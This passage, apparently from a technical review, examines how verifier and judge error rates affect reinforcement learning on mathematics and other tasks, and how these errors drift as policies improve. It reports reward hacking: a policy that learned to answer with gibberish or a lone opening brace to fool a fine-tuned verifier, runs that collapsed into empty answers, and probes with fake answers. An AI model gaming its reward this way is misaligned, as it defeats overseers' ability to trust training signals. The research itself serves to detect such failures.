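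The earlier formula for related labels gives a design effect of 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.53 = 4.7 for groups of eight, meaning that the variance is 4.7 times what it would be for independent labels. Eight labels from one group therefore carry only as much information as 8 / 4.7 = 1.7 independent ones. If a developer labelled 1,494 responses in whole groups, the labels would carry about as much information as 317 independent ones, and the margins of error would be 2.2 times as wide as the binomial formula gives. Labelling one response to each of 317 questions would be just as precise and take about a fifth as many labels.

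This calculation uses one overall error rate for the verifier. Only the correct responses in each group count toward the estimate of ρ⁻, so with four correct responses per group and the same correlation, the design effect would be 2.6.

The 0.53 needs careful interpretation. The paper cautions that question difficulty may explain part of it, since pooling questions with different error rates creates a correlation even if errors are independent within each question. The GPT-4o figures show how strong this effect can be. In the mixture with half of the correct responses from hard questions, independent errors on each question would still produce an intraclass correlation of

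0.242² / (0.248 × 0.752) = 0.31

where 0.242 is the distance of each group's rate from the pooled rate of 0.248.

Some of the 0.53 correlation may also reflect the policy's tendency to get a question consistently right or consistently wrong. The paper computed the correlation from the checkers' verdicts, using the answer keys, because its human labels cover only 5,556 of the 199,984 responses. Verdicts alone don't show whether a rejected answer was actually wrong. About two thirds of the groups received the same mark for all eight responses, which is what such a tendency would produce.

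The reason for the clustering doesn't affect how to plan a clean set, because a second label from the same question adds less information either way. The reason matters more for the correction. If difficulty explains the correlation, using separate error rates for easy and hard questions would correct for much of it. If the responses share a format that the checker can't read, the verifier repeats the same mistake across the group, and no pair of error rates can correct it.

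The correlation also varied by format, from close to zero for answers with units and 0.09 for trailing whitespace to 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. Errors from stray characters, which caused most of the false negatives in the format audit, are therefore among the least clustered. A small pilot would not reliably reveal such differences, since the estimate for answers that were large numbers was 0 after 29 groups and 0.66 after 243.

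A larger policy, Qwen2.5-7B, had a correlation of 0.66. That figure comes from a partial run with a compressed version of the model, so it's weak evidence that clustering gets worse as policies improve.

### The same verifier on stronger models

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a judge's error rates depend on which model wrote the response. To keep the questions the same for all models, they used only problems on which every model gave at least one wrong response. In mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong responses from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B, so ρ⁺ was 0.32 for Llama's responses and 0.83 for Qwen3's. Even if the judge accepted every correct response, J on Qwen3's responses could not exceed 0.17.

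The explanation seems to be the kind of mistake each model makes. Weak models often contradict themselves, make arithmetic errors or never state an answer. Zhou and colleagues analysed 98,782 wrong responses and found fewer of these obvious errors in those from stronger models. A strong model is more likely to miss a case early and then reason coherently to the wrong result. This strengthens the earlier doubt about El Mansouri and colleagues' altered solutions, which resemble a weak model's mistakes.

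Suppose a developer measured this judge on the weaker model and found that it accepted 95% of correct responses, giving a J of 0.63. Suppose it also accepts 95% of the stronger model's correct responses, and 80% of that model's responses are correct. The judge would then accept 92.6% of the stronger model's responses, and the Rogan–Gladen formula with the old rates would estimate the model's accuracy at (0.926 − 0.32)/0.63, or 96%, instead of 80%. J on the stronger model would be only 0.12, so a backward correction with the old rates would leave the average Dr. GRPO advantages at about a fifth of their clean size.

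The pattern held for nearly every judge and in all three subjects. It also appeared with two other prompts, with a 235-billion-parameter judge and, more weakly, with judges that reason at length before deciding. But the comparison is between different models rather than early and late versions of one policy, and training may change a policy's mistakes less than replacing Llama with Qwen does. A judge with a reference answer also has an easier task, because it can compare final answers without finding the flaw in the reasoning.

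Rule-based checkers have a higher false negative rate on stronger models. Huang and colleagues found that Math-Verify rejected 8% of the correct responses from two reasoning models, and a smaller share from weaker models. They attribute this to stronger models solving complicated questions that weaker ones cannot, whose answers are harder for rules to match. Part of the increase therefore comes from a change in which questions have correct responses, as in the mixture of easy and hard questions above. In Zhou and colleagues' study, by contrast, judges accepted a slightly larger share of the correct responses from stronger models. A developer can't assume that an old false negative rate is too low or too high without knowing what kind of verifier it came from.

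### One calibration for two models

A judge can have very different error rates on two models of similar accuracy. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, where their true accuracies were 76.6% and 71.8%. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.094 on Gemma's answers (95% interval −0.056 to 0.247) and 0.382 on Qwen's (0.276 to 0.494). Most of the difference came from correct responses, of which the judge accepted 74.6% from Gemma and 98.8% from Qwen.

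These figures explain the reversed comparison described earlier, in which a shared clean set put the better model 33 points behind. The judge accepted 69.9% of Gemma's responses. If its false positive rate were as high on Gemma's responses as on Qwen's, it would accept that many even from a poor model. Correcting with Qwen's error rates therefore lowers Gemma's estimated accuracy to about 24%, compared with a corrected accuracy of 58% for Qwen.

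Without any correction, the judge still put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Estimating error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++, with labels for both models, correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 15 points, three times the true lead. No estimator can make the comparison reliable when J is this close to zero.

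The task Fiedler gave the judge may explain part of the problem. The judge received each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and had to decide whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient to reach the correct answer. The trusted label recorded only whether the final answer was correct. If the judge rejected sketchy reasoning that accompanied a correct answer, that would count as a false negative, and one model's reasoning may have been less complete than the other's. This makes the very low J less typical of judges that see the final answer, but the warning about sharing a clean set still applies, since a policy's explanations can also change during training.

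In simulations, Fiedler separately varied the judge's quality and the difference in J between the two models. Even a difference of 0.05 made the shared correction's 95% intervals miss the truth too often, and the problem grew as J fell. For example, suppose the judge's two error rates are equal, the models are right 70% and 75% of the time, and J is 0.05 higher on the second model. If the shared correction is estimated from a clean set from the first model, the 5-point lead would look like 6.6 points when J on that model is 0.80, and 9.2 points when it is 0.30.

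Fiedler's two diagnostics are J for each model and the difference between the two values, each with an interval. Biology failed both. Mathematics passed narrowly. J was 0.397 for Gemma and 0.516 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference just included zero. The models were practically tied, with Gemma 0.3 points ahead, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie. When the interval for the difference in J includes zero, there may simply be too few labels to detect a difference.

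The same two diagnostics can be applied to a policy before and after training. If J fell from 0.382 to 0.094 during a run, with the same intervals as in biology, a developer could not be sure that the updates still pointed in the right direction.

### Measurements during training

An audit of fixed responses can show that a verifier's error rates are not constant, but it can't show whether a policy will find and repeat the errors. In controlled runs by Egashira and colleagues, for example, a verifier that started with a lower false positive rate led to a worse policy. Gupta and Joshi conclude from 58 studies that verifiers' errors shift as policies improve. For verifiers with a reference answer, they call this a hypothesis, because the main evidence is Zhou and colleagues' comparison of different models. The range of models studied is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a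 policy used a Qwen model.

The few measurements that Gupta and Joshi report from training runs give mixed results on whether false acceptance grows during training. In one study of incomplete tests for short Python tasks, it did not grow over 800 steps. In another, an AI judge scored medical answers against a list of criteria. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet rose from 39% to 65%, but a strong judge showed no such trend. Drift therefore seems to depend on whether the policy can produce the kinds of answers that the verifier misjudges, and a developer has to measure it for each pairing of policy and verifier.

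Huang and colleagues came closest to doing this for mathematics. At each checkpoint they sampled 1,000 training questions, generated responses with the current policy and compared the training reward with GPT-4o's judgment. The reward came from a rule-based checker and a small language model that rechecked its rejections. Fine-tuning the small model made it more accurate on a fixed set of responses. Among those the rules had rejected, it accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and a larger share of the responses it accepted were correct. In training, though, the fine-tuned version was worse. After about 450 steps the training reward rose sharply while the reward based on GPT-4o's judgment fell, because the policy had learned to answer with gibberish or a single character such as an opening brace. Training with the fine-tuned version gave a best average score of 55.6 on six benchmarks,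 compared with 57.3 for the version without fine-tuning and 55.0 for the rules alone.

Comparing average rewards is a good alarm for this kind of collapse, but it can miss a verifier whose errors balance out. The gap between the average verdict and the true accuracy b is

ρ⁺(1 − b) − ρ⁻b

If a policy is right 60% of the time, a verifier with ρ⁺ = 0.15 and ρ⁻ = 0.10 has a gap of zero, even though J is only 0.75. The same 1,000 labels would have given both error rates at every checkpoint, which are more informative than the gap alone.

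Huang and colleagues also tried to fool verifiers with 13 kinds of fake answer on 471 problems. The fine-tuned model accepted 29.5% of answers that consisted of empty symbols, and the version without fine-tuning accepted 23.6%, but the policy exploited only the fine-tuned model. Such probes can reveal weaknesses that an ordinary clean set would miss, but they don't predict whether a policy will discover them. The verifier xVerify, which gives a verdict without writing out reasoning, accepted almost none of the fake answers. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy with it, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout.

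Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol that would make such results easier to compare. Researchers would label one sample of the policy's own responses from early in the run and another from its end, and report either the two error rates or J for each sample, with an interval. They would also report the verifier's exact version and configuration, the share of responses on which it returns a verdict, and a trusted reward beside the training reward, and they would deliberately try to fool any AI judge. The trusted labels are essential because, as Moya and colleagues prove, ordinary training can't in general reveal errors the verifier accepts.

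The protocol can detect large changes with a modest number of labels. With ρ⁺ = 0.22, ρ⁻ = 0.32 and 200 independent labels per class at each end, the margin on the change in J is about ±0.12. That is enough to detect a shift like the one between Llama's and Qwen's wrong answers, but not a drift of a few points. Wrong responses also become rarer as the policy improves. At 90% accuracy, finding 200 of them takes a random sample of about 2,000 responses, which is easy to label with an answer key but expensive with human annotators.

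Measuring only at the start and end of training also means that the second measurement comes after the developer has paid for the whole run. Gupta and Joshi report that 5 of 10 runs with an AI judge collapsed, mostly by settling into empty answers within about 170 steps. To correct rewards or stop a failing run, the developer also needs smaller samples at regular checkpoints.
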